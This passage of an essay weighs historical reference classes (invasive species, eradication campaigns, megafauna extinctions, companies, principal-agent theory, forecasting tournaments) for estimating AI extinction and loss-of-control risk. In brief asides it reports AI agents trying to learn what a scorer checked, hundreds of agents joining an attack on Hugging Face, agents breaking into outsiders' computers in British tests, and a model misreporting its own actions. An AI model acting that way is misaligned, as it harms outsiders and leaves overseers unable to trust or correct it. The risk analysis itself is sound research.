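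The 2026 cases are therefore mainly evidence about u, the chance that people notice a harm too late. The Medicare breach shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed, and the monitoring flaws and GPT-6.1 Astra's poor reporting of its own actions could lengthen such delays. There is much weaker evidence that AI has raised c, the chance that correction fails once people have noticed. It consists of theorems about idealised agents and tests in which most models stopped when their instructions were clear. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer tried and failed to stop a system.

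## Organisms and institutions as reference classes

If AI agents come to resist removal, the records of organisms and institutions may be a better guide to them than the record of tools. Rats learn to avoid poison, and the company that made the lead additive for petrol sued the US government over its limits on lead, whereas a tool such as a refrigerant does nothing to stay in use. The records of organisms and institutions also include disasters that the record of tools lacks.

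### Introduced species

A species that arrives in a new habitat pursues ends, at least in the sense that it feeds, breeds and avoids danger. Ecologists have counted how often such arrivals succeed. In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter summarised the evidence in the **tens rule**:

- about one in ten imported species appears in the wild
- about one in ten of those establishes a lasting population
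- about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest

Under this rule, one in 1,000 imported species becomes a pest. But Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" to mean anything between 5 and 20 per cent, so the figure could range from one in 8,000 (5 per cent at every step) to one in 125 (20 per cent at every step).

Later counts gave much higher rates for some animals. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer studied the fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. Jeschke and Petr Pyšek later suggested a rate of 50 per cent per step for vertebrates and 25 per cent for other organisms. The table shows what each rule implies for 100 species that have reached the wild.

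| Rule | Establish themselves | Go on to spread or become pests |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10 | 1 |
| 25% per step | 25 | 6 |
| 50% per step | 50 | 25 |

The last column mixes two outcomes, because Williamson and Fitter counted pests while Jeschke counted species that had spread, some of which do little harm. Missing records probably inflate all the rates, since people are more likely to write down that a released bird has begun to nest than that it has disappeared.

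It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI to establish itself. The closest equivalent is a system that keeps running outside anyone's control. Such a system would need computers, electricity and a way to pay for or steal them, whereas a seed needs only soil. On the other hand, a species is more likely to establish itself when more individuals arrive, and a company can start thousands of copies of an agent in an afternoon.

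Even a successful invasive species rarely drives a particular native species extinct. Freitas-Groff gives a rough estimate, based on research on island birds, that each predatory mammal species people introduced raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eating mammals did not raise it. If the predators' effects were independent, ten predator species would raise the chance by nearly 6 points. Many of these birds had evolved without such predators and nested on the ground. Agentic AI would also be new to humanity, but people can study it and change their behaviour within a year.

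### Removing a species

Unlike the record of inventions, eradication campaigns provide a measured rate for c, the chance that people fail to correct a harm they have noticed. In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates, such as rats, cats and goats, from 998 islands. Of these, 88 per cent succeeded, so c was about 12 per cent.

For weeds, c depends heavily on how far the plant has spread. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn reported in 2002 that officials in California usually eradicated weeds that covered less than a hectare. They eradicated about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, about a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000 hectares, and hardly any larger ones. A weed that covered half a hectare and doubled its area every year would pass 1,000 hectares in 11 years. Noticing a harm late therefore makes it harder to correct.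 The simple formula leaves this out because it uses separate values for u and c.

Campaigners have to remove every animal that could breed. If they killed 99.9 per cent of 10,000 rats and the ten survivors doubled in number every three months, there would be 10,000 again in about two and a half years. Rats also adapt by avoiding a new food if they fall ill soon after trying it, so exterminators use poisons that take several days to work.

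The 88 per cent figure covers only campaigns that somebody thought worth attempting, so it leaves out hopeless cases such as removing rats from mainland Asia, which nobody has tried. Removal from a mainland can work if the animal is still confined to one region. Trappers cleared the coypu, a large South American rodent, from eastern England by 1989, about sixty years after fur farmers had imported it.

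Removing a model that runs only on its developer's computers is like clearing rats from a small island, because one organisation controls every place that has to be cleared. Deleting a model that thousands of people have downloaded would be more like clearing rats from a continent. The comparison probably makes removal look too easy in one respect, because an AI agent could read about the methods people use to stop it, while rats can't find out why the poison works slowly.

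### A more intelligent species

Most people who compare AI with an organism have humans in mind. Freitas-Groff records that about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out after people reached their part of the world. If AI is to us as we were to them, the base rate of extinction looks like 50 per cent.

He thought this class deserved the most weight of the six he considered. Arguments such as instrumental convergence are about intelligence in general, so they should hold for intelligent animals as well as machines. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knew the other seven have caused no extinctions. The rate falls to 6.25 per cent when averaged over all eight, and to 0.11 per cent when averaged over about 450 species of primate.

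| Animals that died out or may do so | Humans only | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected for the next century | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

For genera, Freitas-Groff divided by the four genera of great apes and the 72 genera of primates, which is why that row falls less steeply. Within a row, the extinctions, such as the mammoths', stay the same, and only the number of harmless relatives in the denominator changes.

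The division makes more sense as a product of two chances:

chance that a given species dies out = chance that the newcomer is like humans × share of species that died out after humans arrived

Dividing by eight gives AI a one-in-eight chance of being like humans, rather than like gorillas, in whatever made humans so destructive. We can't determine whether that is the right chance by counting apes. Someone who thinks AI will be able to plan, cooperate and invent as people do would put it near 1, while someone who expects AI to remain a set of specialised abilities would put it near 0.

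Using humans alone has the opposite problem. Choosing humans because they caused the extinctions means using the outcome to define the class. Language or the ability to accumulate knowledge would be a fairer criterion, but the class would still have only one living member. The many victims make the 50 per cent look well supported, but only one species is supposed to have killed them. Researchers also still disagree about how many of these animals died from hunting and how many from changes in climate.

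The extinctions took place over about 36,000 years, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of that history AI might fit into a decade. At the pace of a biological species, AI would cause practically no extinctions in ten years. He also tried measuring time by computation, and estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI would do as much computing in its first ten years as humans had done before the megafauna died out. Multiplying by that chance reduces 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, and 6.25 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

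He acknowledged that disease, predation and over-harvesting may explain the animal extinctions but have nothing to do with AI, and replied that all three are examples of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. That seems a reasonable description of the danger, but people disagree about whether AI would expand in this way. He thought the figures might be too low because AI could become much more intelligent than humans, or too high because people get to design it.

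### Chimpanzees, worms and dogs

The comparison with humans assumes that intelligence gave us our power over other animals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Grace made the same point with elephants, which have no obvious control over gnats.

Organisms can cause great destruction without intelligence. Freitas-Groff mentions two ancient cases. Cyanobacteria, microbes that release oxygen, may have set off an ice age that covered most of the planet, and burrowing worms may have wiped out many of the earliest animals. In both cases, the new organism could do something that the life around it had never had to survive.

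Grace suggested that better communication may have been the crucial difference between humans and other apes. If so, a machine could be more intelligent than any individual person without gaining the power that humans have as a group. But this is not very reassuring about AI agents, because they communicated extensively in the Hugging Face incident.

Domesticated animals are a contrary case, because no domesticated species has displaced its owners. Developers keep the models that behave as they want, much as people bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals that suited them. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes and let only the tamest reproduce. Within six generations, some cubs were whimpering for human attention.

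However, the class of domesticated animals includes only the species that people succeeded in domesticating. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 large plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated. They domesticated only 14, and zebras are among the failures. Feral cats have also wiped out birds on several islands, so breeding an animal to live with people doesn't make it safe for everything else. And Belyaev's foxes didn't know that he was testing them, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to work out what the scorer would check.

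### Companies and states

Like organisms, companies and states pursue ends and resist removal. They can also do things that no individual can, such as build an airliner or send an army across an ocean. Some people therefore regard them as superhuman agents that humanity already lives with. Grace used companies to test the argument that advanced AI would be disastrous, by rewriting it roughly like this:

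1. Companies pursue goals.
2. Their goals, such as maximising revenue, differ from what people want, and pursuing them without limit would be disastrous.
3. Companies are far more capable than individuals, so they could take control of the future.

Therefore companies will probably bring about a disaster.

Hardly anyone concludes that companies will take over, although they do cause serious problems, so Grace inferred that the argument about AI proves too much. Defenders of the argument can reply that companies are made of people who hold them back, or that companies are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Grace answered that defenders would then have to add these features to the argument and show that AI lacks them.

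Organisations seem to be superhuman mainly in how much they can do at once. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. A system that reasoned better than any person would be superhuman in a way that companies are not.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with institutions for another reason. They describe markets, bureaucracies and democracy as "social technologies" that help people, whose minds are limited, cope with large societies by simplifying what they need to know. For example, a shopper can respond to a higher price for coffee without knowing about the frost that caused it. Language models similarly condense an enormous body of text.

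Farrell and Shalizi don't think markets, bureaucracies or current AI have intentions, although people often talk as if they did. In an earlier paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they and two co-authors argued against viewing large models primarily as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi would therefore reject the claim that companies and states are superhuman agents.

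But a system can select actions without having intentions. In a 2010 passage that Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter), Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand. He chose "drive" because "purpose" sounded too human. A firm that keeps whatever practices raise its profits will find some harmful ones, whether or not it has a mind, and the same is true of AI agents.

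### What institutions control

Freitas-Groff used companies and states to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might come to control. He did not use them to estimate extinction. The figures he collected measure very different things:

| What he measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Global assets that governments hold | 9% |
| Workers in rich countries whom governments employ | 18% |
| US government spending as a share of the economy | 44% |
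| Global assets that companies hold | 54% or 63% |
| People who are citizens of a state | 99.9% |

For the first ten or fifty years of superhuman AI, he halved these figures and got a range of 4.7 to 50 per cent. He halved them because he assumed that AI was equally likely to take control at the speed of a computer or to be too slow to control much by then.

The top of the range is hard to interpret, since being a citizen of Denmark doesn't put a person under the Danish government's control in the way people fear AI could control them. More generally, Freitas-Groff saw that it is hard to say which resources belong to an institution and which to its members, because institutions consist of people. People also willingly give institutions resources when they buy shares or vote for higher taxes, and they might not do so for AI.

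Institutions have a much worse record of catastrophe than tools. Steinhardt's count of catastrophes includes five wars but no technological accidents. Governments also caused or worsened some of the famines in the count. States have shown that something with goals and great resources can deliberately kill many millions of people, though no war has come close to killing everyone.

As with the apes, the base rate depends on which group we count. The rate is tiny if we divide five wars by every company and state that has ever existed, but alarming if we divide by only the few dozen most powerful states. Whether AI belongs with those states or with small businesses depends on how much power it acquires.

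Correcting an institution can also take a very long time. The East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army larger than Britain's. Parliament passed a law to restrain the company in 1773, but the British government did not take over its territories until 1858, after a rebellion. The long defence of leaded petrol is another example.

### Delegating to an agent who knows more

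Economists have studied what happens when a **principal** hires an agent, meaning someone who acts for another, and can't see everything the agent knows or does. Suppose a shop owner hires a salesman and can't tell whether he is trying. He makes a sale 80 per cent of the time if he tries and 50 per cent if he doesn't, and he would want £30 for the effort. The owner can pay him a bonus for a sale but can't fine him for failing to make one.

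Trying raises his chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £30 / 0.3, or £100, to make the effort worthwhile. On average he then earns £80 for effort that he values at £30. The extra £50 is an **agency rent**, which he gets because she can't watch him. If sales depended more on luck, and trying raised his chance only from 70 to 80 per cent, the bonus would have to be £300 and the rent would be £210.

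In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, gain influence and eventually leave people without control. Hanson wrote that rents depend on factors such as hidden actions, noisy results and how easily agents can coordinate, and that economists had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. Economists' models usually assume agents who are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the resulting rents are modest.

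Hanson expected agents' rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work, so people would gain from better agents even while losing more to them. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with a more capable manager. He thought people who consider AI radically different should have to argue for that view.

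Regents have both overthrown and defended child kings. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483, when the uncle who was supposed to protect him took the throne, and the boy soon vanished. Henry III was nine when he became king in 1216, and his regent, William Marshal, won a civil war for him. Both regents were very capable, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference.

According to Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too*, agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument would then depend on institutions or rivals being strong enough to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Economists usually assume that courts will enforce contracts, and results that rest on this assumption would not apply to an AI system powerful enough to defy the courts.

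For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the literature and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't be used to estimate how often technological surprises happen.

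One commenter noted that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, so their claim to have found almost nothing is hard to check. Hanson objected that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He thought that if models without this unawareness explained real cases badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. Carlier and Davidson answered that economists they had asked saw little to learn from models of unaware principals, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions, such as that an agent can take a disastrous action the principal did not foresee.

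Agency rents also don't measure what agents do with their gains. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate and later use to gain influence or start a conflict. If a worker spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson suggested that rulers killed by their own guards may be a closer comparison than salesmen, but they did not count such cases.

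This research is more useful for ordinary delegation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts between people usually don't cover every situation. Instructions to AI have similar gaps. In the British tests, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A human contractor would normally know not to break into a stranger's computer even if the contract didn't mention it. Economics can help people find such gaps and design better monitoring, but it provides no base rate for catastrophe.

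### Human parts and human speed

The main objection to using institutions as a reference class is that they are made of people. An order to do something terrible has to pass through clerks, engineers or soldiers, and any of them may refuse or tell a journalist. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, accused it on television of misleading the public about nicotine. This safeguard often fails, as wars show, but it makes large secret plans risky.

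Institutions also act slowly enough for people to follow. A company that wanted 700 employees to break into another firm would need weeks to recruit them, and someone would probably report the plan to the police. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without any organized effort to recruit them.

For both reasons, the record of institutions may make AI look safer than it is. Combining institutions with AI could also be dangerous, because a company that replaced its staff with AI agents would keep its goals and money but lose the employees who might have objected. The agents might refuse harmful orders too, but we could not infer that from how people have behaved.

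### What an analogy can establish

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticised most of these comparisons. People have likened AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and companies, and he thought such analogies give the impression of a worked-out model where none exists. He also thought people choose them selectively. For example, he asked why Ajeya Cotra had compared training AI with raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but can maul its owner as an adult, instead of raising a golden retriever.

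He granted that the chimpanzee shows how a carefully raised creature could become dangerous, though it doesn't show that this is likely. He argued that getting a base rate requires looking for all the relevant examples, not just those that create the desired impression.

One reader replied that people should judge an analogy by the point it is meant to make. Shakespeare compared someone to a summer's day, and it would be silly to object that days have no arms. AI may resemble a pet in one way and an alien in another, so asking which it resembles more overall is a mistake. Another reader noticed that Barnett's forecast, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society", makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he meant this as a description of what he expected, not as an argument.

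Barnett is right that a single example cannot show how often control changes hands, but his critic is right that one can settle a more limited point. Carlsmith needed only chimpanzees and mice to refute the idea that a more intelligent species always controls a less intelligent one, since one counterexample refutes a universal rule. The great-ape figures come closer to what Barnett asked for because they include the seven harmless species, but even a full list of apes does not show how similar AI is to any of them.

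### Choosing a class for each question

The table compares the three classes on the differences that people have proposed between AI and earlier technologies.

| Difference | Tools | Organisms | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None, so harms are side effects | They feed, breed and avoid danger | They pursue profit, power or public aims, often inconsistently |
| Generality | Low, except for a few such as electricity | Low, except for humans | High, since a state can take on almost any task |
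| Speed of diffusion | Usually decades | Limited by breeding and travel | Limited by recruiting people |
| Self-improvement | Only through people | Slow, through evolution, except for human learning | Moderate, through research and reorganisation |
| Resistance to correction | None, though owners may resist | Survivors breed and may avoid traps or poison | Lawsuits, lobbying, concealment and sometimes force |

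Tools are still the best reference class for how fast hospitals and banks will adopt AI and what everyday harm it will do there. Eradication campaigns are a better guide to a system that has escaped its developer's control, especially the finding that success depends on how far the target has spread. Institutions fit questions about evading rules, hiding evidence and abusing delegated power. They are also the right class for the companies that own AI, whatever the systems are like.

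The spread of humans is the only close precedent for judging whether more capable AI would displace humanity. It shows that a new kind of agent can be disastrous for its neighbours, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate reliably. No reference class fits rapid self-improvement well. Humans come closest, through learning and invention, but getting from the first stone tools to computers took more than two million years.

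## How much weight the historical asymmetry deserves

An AI agent shares some features with a loom, a rat and a trading company, but it doesn't fully fit in the same category as any of them. Anyone who wants a single estimate of its dangers has to use the historical record of one or combine the records of several.

### Reference class tennis

The choice easily turns into reference class tennis, the trading of rival classes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, criticised in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. His example was the dispute over what would happen once AI could improve itself. A blogger called taw had grouped the idea with prophecies of a new world, none of which, taw said, had come true. Robin Hanson grouped it with the rare occasions when growth suddenly became much faster:

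| Period | Began | Doubling time | Times faster than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 |
| Industry | About AD 1730 | 15 years today | 57 |

Hanson estimated from these figures that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next period. Three jumps can't support such a narrow forecast. Dividing 15 years by each of the earlier speed-ups gives doubling times between three weeks and three months, and the first row measures brain size, not the size of a population or an economy.

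Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Anyone who had expected things to go on as before would have been badly wrong about both. He preferred not to choose one, because whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled the class they chose.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a mailing list in 2005 about whether past cases can help forecast the arrival of AI. Yudkowsky held that the outside view needs past cases that are almost like repeated draws from one barrel, and that no such cases exist for AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested collecting past predictions of unprecedented events and counting how often the events happened. Yudkowsky objected that people who choose a class after forming an opinion will choose one that supports their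 opinion, and asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson granted that choosing data for the answer they give can bias the result. But he thought detailed reasoning about a single case is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it.

The experiments that made the outside view famous support Yudkowsky's claim about its limits. In one that he cites, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Success in predicting shopping is little evidence that the method works for comparing AI with the invention of farming, because those two are much less alike than one year's shopping and another's.

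Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how well people had done when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The challenge is fair because causal reasoning about unprecedented events doesn't have an impressive record either.

The two also disagreed about aliens. Hanson thought earlier meetings between societies were the obvious guide to how meeting aliens would go. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't instead use the trend of such meetings becoming more peaceful as technology improves. The forecast therefore depends on whether we average the past meetings, which gives a grim result, or extend the trend, which gives a cheerful one.

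People who disagree about how well a reference class fits can discount it by different amounts, which at least requires them to state how much they disagree.

### Averaging the classes

Freitas-Groff tried to get past the tennis by using every class he could find. These are his average figures for three of them, each as an estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years:

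| Class | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% |
| Newly capable species | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is about 3.5 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, is much lower:

(0.039 × 0.067 × 0.00005)^(1/3) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Nearly all of this sevenfold difference comes from the known threats. Without them, the arithmetic mean is 5.3 per cent and the geometric mean is 5.1 per cent. If the figure for known threats were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall by more than half.

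The right average depends on what we are unsure about. Suppose one of the three classes gives the true rate for AI, but we have no idea which. AI then has a one-in-three chance of carrying a 6.7 per cent risk and the same chance of carrying each of the other two risks, so the overall risk is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense for several rough measurements of the same quantity, because an estimate ten times too high and another ten times too low cancel out. Forecasters often use a version of it that averages odds instead of probabilities. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one contributor defended that version as the default for pooling estimates of AI risk, but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean.

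For reference classes, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice, since the main doubt is whether AI is more like an asteroid or a new species. But a single class with a high rate can dominate the mean. Adding a fourth class with a rate of 50 per cent would raise it from 3.5 to 15 per cent, so people can still disagree about the result by arguing over which classes belong on the list.

When Freitas-Groff included his other classes and weighted each by how informative he found it, the arithmetic average over fifty years was 3.75 per cent and the geometric average was 0.032 per cent, more than a hundred times lower. He gave 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 as the plausible range for extinction by 2070. He concluded that the danger is more than idle speculation, but that most classes don't support a probability of doom above 50 per cent.

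### Extinction and control

His figures for how much of humanity's resources AI might control are much higher, between 5 and 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. They call for some caution, because his average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5 per cent, is below the lowest of the figures it is supposed to average, 34.3 per cent.

The estimate for control is higher than the one for extinction because taking resources from others is common, while wiping them out is rare. People have taken over a large part of the world's land, and most of the mammal species they took it from still exist. Governments and companies also control a great deal and have not caused human extinction, so they raise the estimate for control but not the one for extinction.

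Most of the control figures are also shares of resources, not chances of a disaster. If AI managed a quarter of the economy exactly as its owners wished, it would count as controlling that quarter, and people might be better off. Freitas-Groff therefore placed the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and a permanent loss of human power, somewhere between his two ranges.

The historical asymmetry is limited evidence. Humanity's survival of dynamite and CFCs is some evidence about the risk of extinction, but hardly any about the risk of losing control to a technology, because neither could have taken control of anything.

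### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

A government might reasonably ignore an estimate that changes a hundredfold depending on which average is used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that such estimates are misleading, because a number looks more trustworthy than the guess behind it. They considered three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

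A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data, which is good enough for setting a premium. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

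A forecaster without suitable cases could use a theory instead. For example, scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can calculate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently with one common scoring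 rule, and about a trillion with another. Their forecasts differ only on the 1 event in 100 with a true probability below 1 per cent, and even then their scores are nearly the same.

The thought experiment exaggerates the problem because it uses only the overall score. Someone could instead check 2,000 events to which the cautious forecaster had given a 1 per cent chance. About 20 should happen if those forecasts were right, but only about 10 would, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Exaggerated fears of rare events can therefore be detected when there are enough similar events to check. There are none for human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for AI.

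Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on risk estimates that reasonable people can reject. They still want governments to act, by choosing policies that help at many levels of risk, including a negligible one. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would increase it.

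*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies more broadly that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has already made an estimate, only a vaguer one. It also argues that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. But they could watch the troops gather, and there had been many comparable crises before.

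The reply also includes an example that unintentionally shows why numbers are useful, because vague words would have hidden the mistake in it. In the example, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a particular huge cyberattack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those beliefs contradict each other, because the attack alone contributes 1 per cent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total.

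How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a precaution would halve the risk of a disaster costing £1 trillion, and that Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 applies to that disaster. If the precaution costs £10 million, it is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.002 per cent, so every estimate in the range supports it. If it costs £100 billion, the risk would have to exceed 20 per cent, which is higher than any estimate in the range. If it costs £1 billion, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. His arithmetic average is above that and his geometric average is below it, so the decision depends on which average is used. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust the estimates in cases like the £1 billion one, but a government can decide the other two without a precise number.

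### What forecasters did with base rates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. The institute paid participants to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

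Base rates were more useful for pandemics than for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that centuries of records on natural plagues imply about a 20 per cent chance of one by 2100, which forecasters could then adjust for better medicine. They had no such record for AI. Waiting won't settle who was right either, because surviving until 2100 is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' figure as under the experts'.

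In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why such gaps persist. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI spent eight weeks exchanging arguments. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

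The sceptics and the worried group disagreed partly because they had different reference classes in mind. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, and the extinctions that often followed. Neither group was typical of its profession. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the worried experts.

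The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the worried group expected it in about 2045. Even people who start by assuming slow change therefore mostly expect the change to take longer, and don't treat the record as a promise that things will turn out well.

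### Forecasts that were too slow

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
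| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants misjudged the speed of technological change in both directions. The sceptics' assumption of slow change served superforecasters badly on AI, which seems to support people who warn about it, but the same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

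Forecasters can also be wrong about how fast AI will improve without being far wrong about how much harm it will do. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed with the worried group about what would happen next. If they had expected such AI in 2070 and it arrived in 2040, it would exist for 60 years before 2100 instead of 30. At the same yearly risk, their estimate would rise from 0.12 per cent to about 0.24 per cent, still about an eightieth of the worried group's. Faster progress might raise the yearly risk by leaving people less time to prepare, but that claim needs its own argument.

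The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Few of the questions had been settled, so a correlation could still emerge when the next group is due to be settled in 2030.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The reassuring argument relies on much the same rule, and someone who predicted every year that technology wouldn't end civilisation would have a perfect record until the year it did.

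### Three uses of the asymmetry

People use the historical asymmetry as a starting point for an estimate, as evidence about how societies correct harm, and as a prediction about AI. It is much better suited to some of these uses than to others.

As a starting point, the historical record can rule out very high risks but can't distinguish between low ones. Suppose that, after discounting, it amounts to five survivals. If half of all threatening inventions killed everybody, the chance of five survivals would be about 3 per cent. At a rate of 1 in 100 it would be 95 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 99.95 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that powerful inventions don't usually cause extinction, though the observer selection effect weakens it. It is almost useless for deciding between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, a difference that matters for many policies.

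A person who knows nothing else about AI could reasonably start with an estimate of a few per cent or less that it is dangerous. That estimate should change readily with evidence about AI itself. If someone starts at 1 per cent and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, their estimate should rise to about 9 per cent.

The asymmetry is most useful as evidence about how people correct harmful technologies. The history of withdrawals includes successes, failures and delays, whereas the record of extinction contains no cases. Past withdrawals also involved courts, companies and regulators, which will deal with AI too. This history is reason to be fairly confident that people will eventually correct many of the everyday harms of AI products, and that some corrections will take decades if an industry resists or the cause is hard to trace. It justifies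 much less confidence about a system that spreads beyond its developer's control or does irreversible damage at once.

Correction may explain why the benefits of past technologies look so much larger than the harms. Suppose good and bad surprises are equally common and each has an effect of one unit a year. If people keep the good ones for a hundred years and remove the bad ones after twenty, the benefits add up to five times the harms. If people could not remove the bad ones, the two totals would be equal. If correction does explain the historical imbalance, the imbalance would carry over to AI only to the extent that people can still correct AI's harms.

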